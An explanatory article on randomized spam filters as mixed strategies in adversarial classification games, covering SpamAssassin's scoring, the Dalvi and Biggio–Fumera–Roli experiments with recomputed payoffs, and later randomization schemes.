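# Randomized classifiers as mixed strategies in adversarial classification games

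## Spam filtering as a game, and what it means to play it at random

A randomized classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes and whose output depends on both the input and a random draw. Since 2006, researchers in computer security and machine learning have proposed such classifiers for settings where someone is trying to get past the classifier, mainly spam filtering but also intrusion detection and fraud detection. The party that runs the classifier is the defender, and the party that shapes inputs to get past it, such as a spammer, is the attacker. An attacker who knows exactly how a fixed classifier works can tailor inputs to it. Randomizing is meant to make this harder by keeping the attacker from predicting the output. The drawback is that the defender will sometimes use a worse classifier than the best one available. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results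 depend on what someone else chooses, can be used to work out when randomizing is worthwhile despite this drawback, and what probabilities the defender should use.

### How a scoring filter decides, and how to get past it

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter from the Apache Software Foundation, is a convenient example because its workings are public. It consists largely of rules, each of which tests for one feature of a message, such as a phrase in the body, an oddity in the headers, or a match in a database of known bulk mail. Each rule has a weight, called a score. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the scores of all the rules that match and declares the message spam if the sum reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5. Apache SpamAssassin's reference manual, *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, describes that value as "quite aggressive" and recommends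 something like 8 or 10 for internet providers. Scores can be negative, so that a feature typical of legitimate mail lowers the sum.

In version 2.63, according to Safari Books Online's *Sample Rules*, a message that matches an entry in Pyzor, a shared database of bulk mail, gets 3.451 points, and a match in a similar database called DCC adds 2.169. A message that matches both and nothing else scores 5.620, which makes it spam at a threshold of 5 and acceptable at a threshold of 8. A spammer who varies the text until DCC no longer recognizes it lowers the score to 3.451 and gets through at either threshold.

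A low threshold raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags, while a high one raises the false negative rate, the share of spam that it lets through. SpamAssassin's developers set the weights by training a perceptron, a simple neural network that learns one weight per feature, to keep both rates low (Apache SpamAssassin, *How are the scores assigned?*). They train it on about a million messages, which some 15 volunteers sort by hand, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*. Spammers wrote all the spam in this set before they saw the new weights.

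Spammers can see the current scores, which are in two files in every installation and in the project's public repository. Apache SpamAssassin's *Scores* lists the locations. A spammer can install a copy, run a draft through it, and edit the draft until its scores add up to less than 5.

Keeping the weights private helps somewhat, though probably less than one would like. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work had unrealistically given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. They gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as scoring filters do. The algorithms worked on real spam data. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli contrast "security by obscurity", which relies on hiding details of the system, with security by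 design, where the designer works out the likely attacks before deployment. A randomized filter falls somewhere between the two, because the defender can publish the rules, the candidate weights and the odds, and has to hide only the outcome of the draw, much as a cryptographer publishes the cipher and hides the key.

### Best responses in turn

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic treatment of this contest as a game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses a rule for rewriting messages. The attacker can rewrite only spam, not legitimate mail or the defender's training data. In game theory, each of these moves is a pure strategy, meaning a single choice, such as one fixed filter or one fixed way to modify a message.

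Suppose the attacker starts from a spam message $x$ and sends a version $x'$ of it. The attacker's payoff is

$$U_A = G(C(x')) - W(x, x')$$

where $C(x')$ is the filter's verdict, $G$ is the gain from that verdict (high if the message passes), and $W$ is the evasion cost: what the attacker loses by modifying the message, in effort or because the new text sells less. Each changed feature has its own cost, $W$ is their sum, and an unchanged message costs nothing. A best response is the choice that pays a player most, given what the other player does, and here it takes two steps. The attacker finds the cheapest version that the filter passes. If that version costs less than getting through is worth, the attacker sends it, and otherwise leaves the message alone. (Finding the cheapest version exactly is NP-hard, since it contains the knapsack problem, but Dalvi and colleagues get as close as they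 like with dynamic programming.)

The defender earns something for every correct verdict and loses something for every wrong one. The model also deducts something for measuring features, which matters in counter-terrorism but hardly at all in e-mail. In the experiments, the defender earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for a blocked legitimate one. These payoffs set the threshold, so a defender who maximizes expected payoff flags a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1 when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 10, and 500.5 to 1 when it is 1,000. The filter was naive Bayes, which has the same form as SpamAssassin. It adds up one number per feature, the logarithm of how much more common that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail, and compares the sum with a threshold.

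A defender who foresees the attacker's best response can correct for it. For each incoming message $x'$, the defender works out which spam messages the attacker would have turned into $x'$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the version the attacker sends in place of $x$. A message that looked innocent before is now suspicious if it looks just like a rewritten spam message would.

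The effect in the experiments was large. One of the two test collections, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the simplest scenario, the attacker could only add words. Each added word reduced the attacker's payoff by 1, and getting a message through raised it by 20. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the attacker added words. The filter adjusted for the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, compared with two for the ordinary filter. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adjusted one missed 164.

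These figures are for a defender who moves last, though. Dalvi and colleagues assume the attacker believes the filter is the ordinary one. The corrected filter is also fixed, so once the attacker learns of it, the attacker can adapt again.

The usual way to end such a regress is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Dalvi and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it. They proved that an equilibrium exists in one special case, where every change to a message costs either one unit or infinitely much, but they thought computing one was hopeless in general. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible filters, so with only ten features the number of filters has 309 digits. Equilibrium strategies also assume an opponent who plays optimally,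 which they considered "highly unrealistic" here. So the two sides in their model take turns, and each plays a pure best response to the other's last move.

When the researchers let the defender and the word-adding attacker keep taking turns on Ling-Spam, the two sides never settled, and the defender's average payoff alternated between two values. The attacker pads spam with the words that the filter treats as the strongest signs of innocent mail. After retraining on this spam, the filter stops treating those words as innocent, so the attacker switches to others. The first words then disappear from the spam, so the next filter treats them as innocent again, and the attacker goes back to them.

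This does not prove that the game has no stable pair of fixed strategies. The simulated attacker treated every new filter as naive Bayes, which was only approximately true, and some later models of filter and spammer have an equilibrium in pure strategies. But play also cycles endlessly in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors when each player responds to the other's last move, and the remedy in those games is to play unpredictably.

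In *A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing*, Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis (2005) instead modeled a game between spammers and e-mail users. They used it to predict which strategies the two groups would eventually adopt and to tune filters accordingly.

### The suggestion to place the boundary at random

Two years after Dalvi and colleagues published their game, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) suggested some randomness in the placement of a classifier's decision boundary as a defense against targeted attacks. They made the suggestion in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, where they catalogued attacks on learning systems and possible defenses, and they did not model it as a game. The decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier accepts from those it rejects. An attacker who needs one or a few particular messages to get through depends heavily on where the boundary runs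 near those messages, because a small shift can reverse the verdict. An attacker who is happy with any message that gets through is less sensitive to such shifts. A targeted attack on a randomized boundary takes more work if the attacker also gets only imperfect feedback from the filter.

They were mainly thinking of an attack on training, where the attacker slips messages into the training data to move the boundary past the target. But their table of defenses also lists randomization against targeted probing of a finished classifier, which is much closer to the case of the spammer with a draft and a copy of SpamAssassin. They knew of a precedent in digital watermarking, where random thresholds in the program that checks for a watermark increase the number of probes an attacker needs to remove it.

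They described their whole discussion of defenses as speculative and left its practical value to future research. They warned that randomization would increase the classifier's base error rate as well as the attacker's work, and they called how much to randomize an open problem. In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli took up the suggestion in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, choosing secretly and at random among many sets of SpamAssassin weights.

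### Mixed strategies, with two filters as an example

Once the game has payoffs, "the right amount" has an exact meaning. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies, and the player draws one according to those probabilities. A randomized classifier is a mixed strategy for the defender. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), a paper on later classifiers of this kind, defines a randomized classifier this way.

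In this invented example, a defender has two filters, A and B, that flag the same small share of legitimate mail. The spammer knows both filters and can tailor a message to evade either one. The table shows the share of spam each filter catches.

| | Filter A | Filter B | A with probability 6/13, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam aimed at A | 10% | 70% | 42.3% |
| Spam aimed at B | 80% | 10% | 42.3% |
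| Unmodified spam | 95% | 90% | 92.3% |

If the defender always uses A, the spammer aims at A and the defender catches 10% of the spam. Switching to B raises the catch rate to 70% until the spammer aims at B. The rate then falls back to 10%, and A is again the better choice. No pair of pure strategies is stable, and a defender with a fixed filter is guaranteed to catch only 10%.

If the defender uses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it catches a share $0.1p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.6p$ of the spam aimed at A, and a share $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7p$ of the spam aimed at B. The first share falls as $p$ rises and the second grows, and the spammer will pick whichever is lower. The defender therefore does best where the two are equal, at $p = 6/13$, or about 46%. It then catches 42.3% of the spam, whichever filter the spammer aims at. Choosing between the filters by a fair coin toss would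 guarantee nearly as much, 40%.

The spammer can also randomize, aiming at A with probability 7/13 and at B otherwise, so that neither filter catches more than 42.3%. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can improve on 42.3% by changing only its own strategy.

So far the example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Every message the defender catches is one the spammer fails to deliver. As a result, it does not matter who moves first. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after seeing the probabilities but not the draw. This order fits spam filtering rather well, because a filter has to be running before anyone can study it. Even a spammer who reads the odds "6/13" in the defender's documentation cannot push the catch rate below 42.3%.

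It also answers part of the complaint that equilibrium play presupposes an optimal opponent. The 42.3% is a floor, because a clumsy spammer can do no better against the mixture than an optimal one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* makes this point for a richer game. The 2016 paper of the same title bases its advice to sceptical defenders on it, since the defender's equilibrium mixture there minimizes the largest loss that an attacker, rational or not, can inflict. The mixture may not be the best reply to a particular clumsy opponent, however, since a defender who knew that all the spam was aimed at A would run B.

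The accuracy loss of a randomized classifier is how much worse it does than the best fixed one when nobody tries to evade it. In the bottom row, filter A catches 95% of unmodified spam and the mixture catches 92.3%, so the accuracy loss is 2.7 points. The mixture gains 32.3 points on spam from senders who adapt to the filter. The two options break even when these senders account for one spam message in thirteen. The defender should use A alone if the share is lower and the 6/13 mixture if it is higher. With these numbers, no odds between those two choices ever beat both.

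### One draw or many

"Use A with probability 6/13" can describe two systems. With a one-time draw, the defender picks a filter at random once, keeps the result secret and runs that filter from then on. With a per-message draw, the defender picks again for every incoming message. The expected catch rate is 42.3% either way, provided the spammer knows nothing about the outcome of the draw.

The proviso matters a great deal when the defender draws the filter only once. A spammer who aims at A faces a filter that catches either 10% or 70% of the campaign, and can find out which by sending a few test messages to their own account. The spammer then knows which filter is in use, and because it stays fixed, the catch rate is back at 10%. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to learn the classifier's state, and Lowd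 and Meek's work on reverse engineering is a reason to take that seriously. A single draw stays secret only for a limited time, though the defender can lengthen the search by adding candidate filters and can redraw from time to time.

If the filter is drawn at random for each message, a spammer can learn the odds by probing, but the calculation above already assumes that the spammer knows them. However, a spammer who keeps resending the same message will eventually meet the filter that passes it. This helps a spammer who needs only one delivery much more than one who wants to reach a million mailboxes. Legitimate senders are affected too, since the same newsletter may reach the inbox on Monday and the spam folder on Tuesday.

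### A message that evades both filters

The table leaves out an option that a competent spammer would look for, a message that gets past both A and B. Suppose such a message exists and each filter catches it 10% of the time. Any mixture of the two then also catches it 10% of the time. If it is no harder to write than the others, the spammer sends nothing else, and the defender has given up 2.7 points of accuracy without gaining any advantage from randomizing.

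The mixture can still protect the defender if evading both filters costs the spammer enough. Suppose a delivered message is worth 1 to the spammer, and the all-round message, which evades both filters, costs $d$ more than a message that evades only one. Against the 6/13 mixture, a message aimed at one filter gets through 57.7% of the time and the all-round message 90% of the time. The spammer does better with the all-round message if $d$ is less than the difference, 0.323. If $d$ is greater, the spammer does better by aiming at one filter, and the defender still blocks 42.3% of the spam.

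For smaller values of $d$, the defender can still catch more than 10% of spam by mixing less evenly. If $d$ is 0.2 and the defender uses A with probability 2/3, spam aimed at A gets through 70% of the time. The all-round message gets through 90% of the time but costs 0.2 more, so the spammer's payoff is the same. If the probability of A is slightly above 2/3, the spammer prefers to aim at A, and the defender catches just under 30%. In general, the defender can guarantee a catch rate of about 10% plus $d$, up to the ceiling of 42.3%.

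This works only because the defender commits first. If the spammer aims at A, the defender would want to switch to B and catch 70%, so this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. A spammer who expected the switch would not aim at A. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because the effort of writing an evasive message is a loss to the spammer that doesn't benefit the defender. When a model includes this effort, which of the two equilibrium concepts it uses can matter a good deal.

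In practice, the size of $d$ depends on how much the filters have in common. If A and B put similar weights on the same words, the padding that brings a message under one threshold also brings it under the other, and $d$ is close to zero. If the filters rely on different features, the spammer has to make two sets of changes and $d$ is larger, but a defender who wants two such filters may have to accept one that is noticeably worse than the other on ordinary mail.

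## Drawing SpamAssassin's weights at random: Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008

Biggio and colleagues seem to have been the first to test on a real spam filter whether a random draw helps when the candidate filters are similar. They used a single-round version of the game of Dalvi and colleagues. The defender trains a filter as though nobody will attack it, and the attacker then rewrites each spam message in whatever way benefits the attacker most. They compared an attacker who knows the exact filter with one who knows only the candidate filters and the probability of each.

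Biggio, Fumera and Roli used "randomness" to mean anything about the filter that the attacker cannot know exactly, such as a secret training set or the random starting weights of a neural network. In their experiment, the defender draws one of a hundred sets of SpamAssassin weights once, before any mail arrives.

### What the spammer loses by not knowing the boundary

Suppose a delivered message is worth $g$ to the spammer and a blocked one nothing, with the evasion cost $W(x, x')$ as before. If $q(x')$ is the probability that the drawn filter passes $x'$, a spammer who knows only the odds expects a payoff of

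$$q(x')\,g - W(x, x')$$

and sends the version for which this is highest.

The true payoff is either $g - W$ or $-W$, depending on the draw. The spammer's estimate is too low by $(1-q)g$ for a change that would work and too high by $qg$ for one that would fail. Biggio and colleagues concluded that an uninformed spammer will sometimes leave a message alone when a small change would have got it through, and sometimes waste effort on changes that fail. The spammer may even alter a message that would have passed as it was, and so get it blocked.

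These errors average to zero, because the spammer undervalues a change by $(1-q)g$ with probability $q$ and overvalues it by $qg$ with probability $1-q$. The spammer is at a disadvantage because they must make one choice for all the possible filters, while an informed spammer could make a different choice for each.

In the paper's example, getting a message through is worth 5, and the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between a lenient filter and a strict one. A small change to the message costs 3 and gets it past only the lenient filter. A large change costs 6 and gets it past both.

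| Spammer's payoff | Knows the filter is lenient | Knows the filter is strict | Knows only the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the message alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Large change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A spammer who knows which filter was drawn makes the small change against the lenient filter and leaves the message unchanged against the strict one. The message gets through half of the time, and the spammer's average payoff is 1. A spammer who knows only the probability of drawing each filter does best to leave the message unchanged, and it never gets through.

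### Does the defender gain?

Knowing less can never help the attacker in this model, because an informed spammer could always ignore the information and act like an uninformed one. But the attacker's ignorance does not necessarily help the defender. If the large change cost 4 instead of 6, the uninformed spammer would make it every time and get past both filters, for a payoff of 1. An informed spammer would also get through every time, but with an average payoff of 1.5, because the small change is enough against the lenient filter. Secrecy would then lower the spammer's average payoff by 0.5 without blocking any more spam.

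The same thing happens if the large change costs 6 but the small one costs only 2. The uninformed spammer makes the small change for an expected payoff of 0.5 and gets through half the time, as often as an informed one. With the large change at 6, secrecy reduces the amount of delivered spam only if the small change costs between 2.5 and 5. Below 2.5, the uninformed spammer makes the small change anyway, and above 5, even an informed spammer would not make it.

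Keeping the draw secret never increases the amount of spam the defender misses. A spammer who maximizes expected payoff never makes a change that lowers their payoff by more than a delivered message raises it. So if a spammer gets past a filter without knowing which one was drawn, a spammer who did know would also have chosen to get past it.

But this compares a secret draw with a leaked one, and a defender's alternative to randomizing is usually the best fixed filter. In the example, the strict filter alone also stops the message, even if the spammer knows all about it. The defender would mix in the lenient filter because it blocks less legitimate mail. Choosing the strict filter with a probability of just over 40% is enough to make the small change unprofitable, so the defender can deter this spammer and still run the lenient filter most of the time.

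There is some evidence that spammers can sometimes easily evade every candidate filter at once, though it is hard to say in general how often. Lowd and Meek tested two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, against spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail. Without any feedback from the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either one. Keeping secret which of the two was running would probably have done little against this attack.

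Biggio and colleagues considered another objection, that real spammers rarely know the filter exactly and so are already uninformed. They replied that a defender can still benefit by making the attacker even more uncertain. They also warned that too much randomness could produce a poor filter and cancel the benefit.

### The experiment with a hundred sets of weights

Biggio, Fumera and Roli used the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages, and the 619 SpamAssassin rules available to them. They trained SpamAssassin's text classifier, which learns from examples, on the first 10,000 messages and used the next 10,000 to find new weights for the rules. To get each set of weights, they drew 1,000 messages at random with replacement (a bootstrap sample) from this second group and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns a weighted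 sum that separates two classes. They repeated this to get 100 sets of weights, each equally likely to be used. They chose samples of 1,000 as a good compromise between keeping the attacker uncertain and keeping the filters accurate.

The experiment used the last 55,419 messages for testing. Rewriting real spam to suit 619 rules was not feasible, so the simulated spammer could lower the score of any rule at will. Each reduction lowered the spammer's utility by the same amount, and getting a message through raised it by 5. The uninformed spammer knew all 100 sets of weights and that they were equally likely.

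On unmodified mail, the randomly drawn filters missed 0.97% of spam on average. This rose to 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use, and to 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 candidates. Hiding the choice of weights therefore prevented a little under half of the increase, which is substantial given that the filters were trained with the same algorithm on overlapping samples of the same mail.

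Biggio, Fumera and Roli considered these results pessimistic for the defender, since a real spammer would have to estimate the odds and could not tailor the attack to the test messages. The freedom to lower any score also favors the attacker. I would add that a real spammer might find some reductions much easier than others, which could make the results better or worse for the defender.

The drawn filters blocked 0.69% of legitimate mail with or without an attack, because the spammer can only change spam. SpamAssassin with its default weights blocked 0.15%, but it missed 9.78% of unmodified spam, ten times as much as the drawn filters. The false positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points across the 100 sets of weights, so a defender who draws once and keeps the result could easily end up blocking 1% of legitimate mail.

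### Payoffs above the maximum

Biggio and colleagues gave the defender 1 point for each correct classification, −1 for each missed spam message and −100 for each blocked legitimate message. No filter can average more than 1 on this scale, but the payoffs they published for the filters with randomly drawn weights are 1.67 without an attack, 1.30 against the informed spammer and 1.46 against the uninformed one.

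The correct values follow from the error rates. A missed spam message lowers the defender's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1, and a blocked legitimate message lowers it by 101. If a share $s$ of the mail is spam, the average payoff is

$$1 - 2s\,\mathrm{FN} - 101(1-s)\,\mathrm{FP}$$

where FN is the share of spam that the filter misses and FP the share of legitimate mail that it blocks. About two thirds of the corpus is spam, which gives the values in the fourth column below.

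| | Missed spam | Blocked legitimate mail | Recomputed payoff | Published payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Drawn weights, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Drawn weights, spammer knows the draw | 19.55% | 0.69% | 0.51 | 1.30 |
| Drawn weights, spammer knows the candidates | 11.21% | 0.69% | 0.62 | 1.46 |

The likely cause is a sign error. If the percentages are shares of all mail, instead of shares of spam and of legitimate mail, the payoff for the default weights is exactly the published 0.65. The other three published values also match, to within rounding, if one adds 100 for each blocked legitimate message instead of subtracting it. With the sign corrected, this reading gives 0.28, −0.09 and 0.08 for the drawn weights. It isn't clear which reading is right, but both put the four rows in the same order.

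A smaller problem is that the spammer's published payoffs seem to leave out the cost of the spammer's changes, which the model subtracts. The payoffs are 0.98 for the informed spammer and 0.56 for the uninformed one, each 5 times the share of missed spam. If so, both figures are too high, and the true gap between them may be larger or smaller.

The main finding holds after the correction, because the last three rows have the same false positive rate and the mistake shifts their payoffs by the same amount. Secrecy still recovers a little under half of the payoff the defender loses to the attack. The comparison with the default weights does change. In the published table, the drawn filters appear far better than default SpamAssassin even when the spammer knows the weights, but after the correction they are worse than default SpamAssassin on ordinary mail.

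The best fixed filter is at least as good on unmodified mail as the default weights, so the accuracy loss is at least 0.06 per message, or 0.37 if the percentages are shares of all mail. Randomness does not cause all of this loss. Much of it may come from training on only 1,000 messages, or from a threshold that happens to catch more spam but also misclassify more legitimate mail. Separating these effects would require results for the best of the 100 filters, or for one SVM trained on all 10,000 messages, and the table includes neither.

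### Default SpamAssassin under attack

The simulated spammer never attacked the default weights, so the experiment also lacks the comparison a defender would most want, though one can work out roughly what would have happened. Under the default weights, the smallest change that evades the filter brings the score just below the threshold of 5. A spammer who gains 5 from a delivered message will make this change if the message originally scored less than 10. The attacked filter would therefore miss roughly all the spam that scores below 10. If that is less than about 25% of the spam, the default weights beat the secret draw even under attack, on the per-class reading of the error rates. On the other reading, the break-even point is about 58%.

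A year later, *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) did test the default weights against a spammer of this kind. But the chapter studied what happens when a defender keeps adding rules, presented the payoffs as curves, and set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10 instead of 100, so its results do not settle the comparison. The spammer gained less from the attack as the number of rules grew from 119 to 619. When the spammer was still using the best strategy against the previous set of rules, the new rules caught most of the spam that had got past the old ones.

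Other results from the same group suggest that the default weights would have held up fairly well. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, compared them with weights from a single SVM. This time they measured an attack's strength by the number of rules whose outcome the spammer could change, and let the spammer start with the rules that carry the most weight. The default weights were much more robust than the SVM's. SpamAssassin's developers adjust them by hand to make the filter more robust, since they do not trust weights taken directly from a learning algorithm.

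SVM weights can be very fragile. In one of the 2009 experiments, a single SVM missed about 70% of spam once the spammer could suppress one rule per message. So the 19.55% in the 2008 experiment probably overstates how badly a good fixed filter would do, and some of the gain from secrecy may have only offset a weakness that the SVMs introduced. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their earlier work on randomization had not produced "clear-cut conclusions", which they attributed to unrealistic assumptions in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

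### Drawing one filter or combining them all

A defender who has trained 100 filters can average their weights into a single fixed filter that takes no more computation to run than any one of them. Researchers have long used such combinations to improve accuracy, and the 2010 paper is about whether they also make a filter harder to evade.

The idea came from Kolcz and Teo, who argued that a linear filter is easy to evade if a few features have most of the weight. Spreading the weight more evenly forces the spammer to change more features. Biggio and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In bagging, the defender trains each filter on a different bootstrap sample, as in the 2008 experiment, and averages the results. In the random subspace method, the defender trains each filter on all the messages but uses only a random subset of the features.

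They measured evenness on a scale from 0, where one feature has all the weight, to 1, where all features have equal weight. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. They counted only the area at false positive rates up to 10%, so a perfect filter scores 0.1. These are some of their results for SpamAssassin's rules on unmodified mail.

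| Weights | Accuracy (maximum 0.1) | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's defaults | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
| Single SVM | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| Average of 10 SVMs, bagging | 0.0984 | 0.159 |
| Average of 20 SVMs, each with 30% of the rules | 0.0968 | 0.434 |

Bagging hardly changed the weights, and the bagged filters were about as easy to evade as a single SVM. The random subspace method made the filters considerably harder to evade. Against strong attacks, they did as well as the default weights, and sometimes better. For filters that work directly on the words of a message, the pattern was roughly reversed, and bagging was more reliable.

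Biggio and colleagues' explanation is that nine of SpamAssassin's rules, which report the output of its text classifier, are by far the best at telling spam from legitimate mail. An SVM trained on all the rules will therefore rely heavily on those nine, whichever messages it learns from. The 100 filters in the 2008 experiment were trained on bootstrap samples, so they probably all shared this weakness, and a spammer who evaded the text classifier would have been much closer to evading all of them. Training the filters on random selections of rules would have made them more varied and a better basis for a random draw, though some would also have been less accurate.

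Drawing one filter at random and averaging the filters' weights treat a half-disguised spam message differently. Suppose one filter gives 6 points for a first rule and none for a second, and another filter does the reverse. The averaged filter gives 3 points for each rule, so it flags messages that match either rule if the threshold is 3, but only messages that match both if the threshold is 5. If a spammer changes a message that matched both rules so that it matches only one, the averaged filter always catches it at the lower threshold and never at the higher one. A filter drawn by coin toss catches it half the time at either threshold. The same is true of a legitimate message that happens to match one rule, so drawing is a compromise between a strict and a lenient way of combining the filters, for both spam and legitimate mail.

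The strict way to combine filters is to run them all and block whatever any of them flags. In their 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues divided SpamAssassin's rules among several filters and combined them this way. When the spammer could suppress one rule per message, the combined filters missed 35% to 45% of spam, while the single SVM missed about 70%. On unmodified mail, however, the single SVM caught more spam and blocked less legitimate mail. Its weighted error, with a false positive counted as 100 times as bad as a false negative, was two to three times lower.

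An averaged filter doesn't depend on keeping its weights secret, which is an advantage over a one-time draw. But a spammer can check a draft against the published weights and know whether it will pass. None of the three papers compares a random draw with the average of the same candidates, so they provide no direct evidence on which is better. Biggio and Roli returned to random draws in a 2016 paper with Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues.

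### Secrets and random draws in practice

The 2010 experiments also show how much knowledge of the filter can help an attacker. The researchers counted how many words a spammer had to add or disguise to lower the accuracy score of a filter with 20,000 word features from over 0.099 to 0.08. A spammer who knew how the filter ranked the words needed fewer than 20 changes. One with a partly scrambled ranking needed more than 60, and one who didn't know the ranking at all needed more than 400. A list of 100 similar candidates hides much less information than this from the attacker.

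Spammers can also learn how a secret filter behaves by testing it. According to Apache's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, SpamAssassin's developers began to see random text in spam after the appearance of Vipul's Razor, a shared database that recognizes known spam by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Random text changes the fingerprint, and the developers assumed that spammers were targeting Razor and similar public systems. They later read in the documentation of a spam-sending program that the random text was really meant to get past a secret system of the same kind at AOL. The spammers had apparently worked out how that system behaved by trial and error. According to the blog post *Spam* (2004), by a member of the SpamAssassin team, spammers do this by opening an account with AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail and sending test messages to it until one arrives.

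If the filter draws one of 100 candidate sets of weights and keeps it, a spammer could in principle identify that set with seven test messages, provided each message gets past about half of the sets that are still possible. The share of missed spam would then rise from 11.21% back to 19.55%.

Microsoft had a design for randomizing the verdict on each message before any of the academic work. *Obfuscation of spam filter*, a patent application by Goodman, Rounthwaite and Platt that dates back to June 2003, aims to hinder reverse engineering and to stop spammers from finding a message that gets through almost every time. According to its abstract, the system adds a random or pseudo-random number to a message's score before comparing it with the threshold. Alternatively, the defender can deploy several filters instead of the single best one.

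The number can depend on the time, the user, or a hash of the message or of its most important features. These options avoid some weaknesses of drawing afresh for every message. If the number depends on a hash of the message, resending the message produces the same verdict, so the spammer gains nothing by repetition. If it depends only on the important features, changing a few irrelevant words doesn't help either. If it depends on the user, a message that reaches the spammer's own test account may still be blocked for other users.

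A patent application doesn't show that anyone used the design. No mail provider appears to have documented drawing its filter, weights or threshold at random, although a provider that did so might well prefer not to disclose it.

The closest documented case is Vipul's Razor itself. From version 2 on, one of its four detection methods hashes only part of the message, chosen by a random number that changes from time to time. Spammers cannot know which part will be hashed after the next change, so altering one passage no longer reliably evades detection. The draw selects text to compare with known spam rather than choosing among trained classifiers, but it shows that a regularly repeated secret draw is practical on a large scale. Razor's author, Vipul Ved Prakash, told Haskins (2005) in an *ISPadmin* interview that over a million people were reporting spam to the system.

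## Choosing between two filters: when equal odds are best and when one filter is

Biggio and colleagues gave each of their hundred sets of weights the same probability, although some sets were better than others. Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, concluded that a defender should give all the filters equal odds, even if some are more accurate. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied the choice between two filters of any accuracy. In most of their cases, the defender should either choose between the two with equal odds or use the better filter alone, depending on the kind of attack.

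### Switching between filters that use different features

Colbaugh and Glass described each message by 20 numbers, which they got by compressing the frequencies of more than 250,000 words. The attacker disguises spam by adding a vector $a$ to a message's numbers $x$, and the defender chooses a vector of weights $w$. The two sides play

$$\min_w \max_a \left[ -\alpha\|a\|^3 + \beta\|w\|^3 + \sum_i \text{loss}\left(y_i,\, w^T(x_i + a)\right) \right]$$

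where $y_i$ is the correct label of message $i$ and the loss is higher the worse the filter does on it. The attacker wants a high loss, and the term with $\alpha$ is the evasion cost, which grows with the size of $a$. The term with $\beta$ keeps the defender from fitting the training data too closely.

One way to use this model is to train a single fixed filter that anticipates the attack. Colbaugh and Glass trained one on 2,000 old messages and ran it on the next four years of mail. It lost almost no accuracy, while an ordinary naive Bayes filter lost a good deal.

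Their other defense, which they call a moving target, is randomized. The defender trains one filter on each of several random subsets of the features and from time to time switches to a filter drawn at random. The defender therefore draws more than once, but not for every message. They treat this defense as a repeated game in which only the defender knows which filter is running. Attackers watch the verdicts, so they learn something about a filter each time it is used.

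Colbaugh and Glass prove that the defender should draw from all the filters with equal probability at every switch, regardless of which filter ran last. The theorem holds when each filter works well before attackers have studied it and attackers are good enough at reverse engineering to do each filter substantial damage. They explain that if the defender favors an especially accurate filter, attackers get more chances to learn it, and it ends up less effective than the others. Their proof relies on a result from control theory that the player with hidden information does best by keeping the opponent as uncertain as possible.

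If two filters are equally accurate and equally hard to evade, a simpler argument also shows that equal odds are best. For any particular attack, the defender's expected result changes linearly with the probability of using the first filter. The attacker picks the attack that is worst for the defender at the chosen odds, so the result the defender can guarantee follows the lowest of these lines, which makes a concave curve. The curve is also symmetric, because swapping the filters changes nothing, so it reaches its maximum at equal odds.

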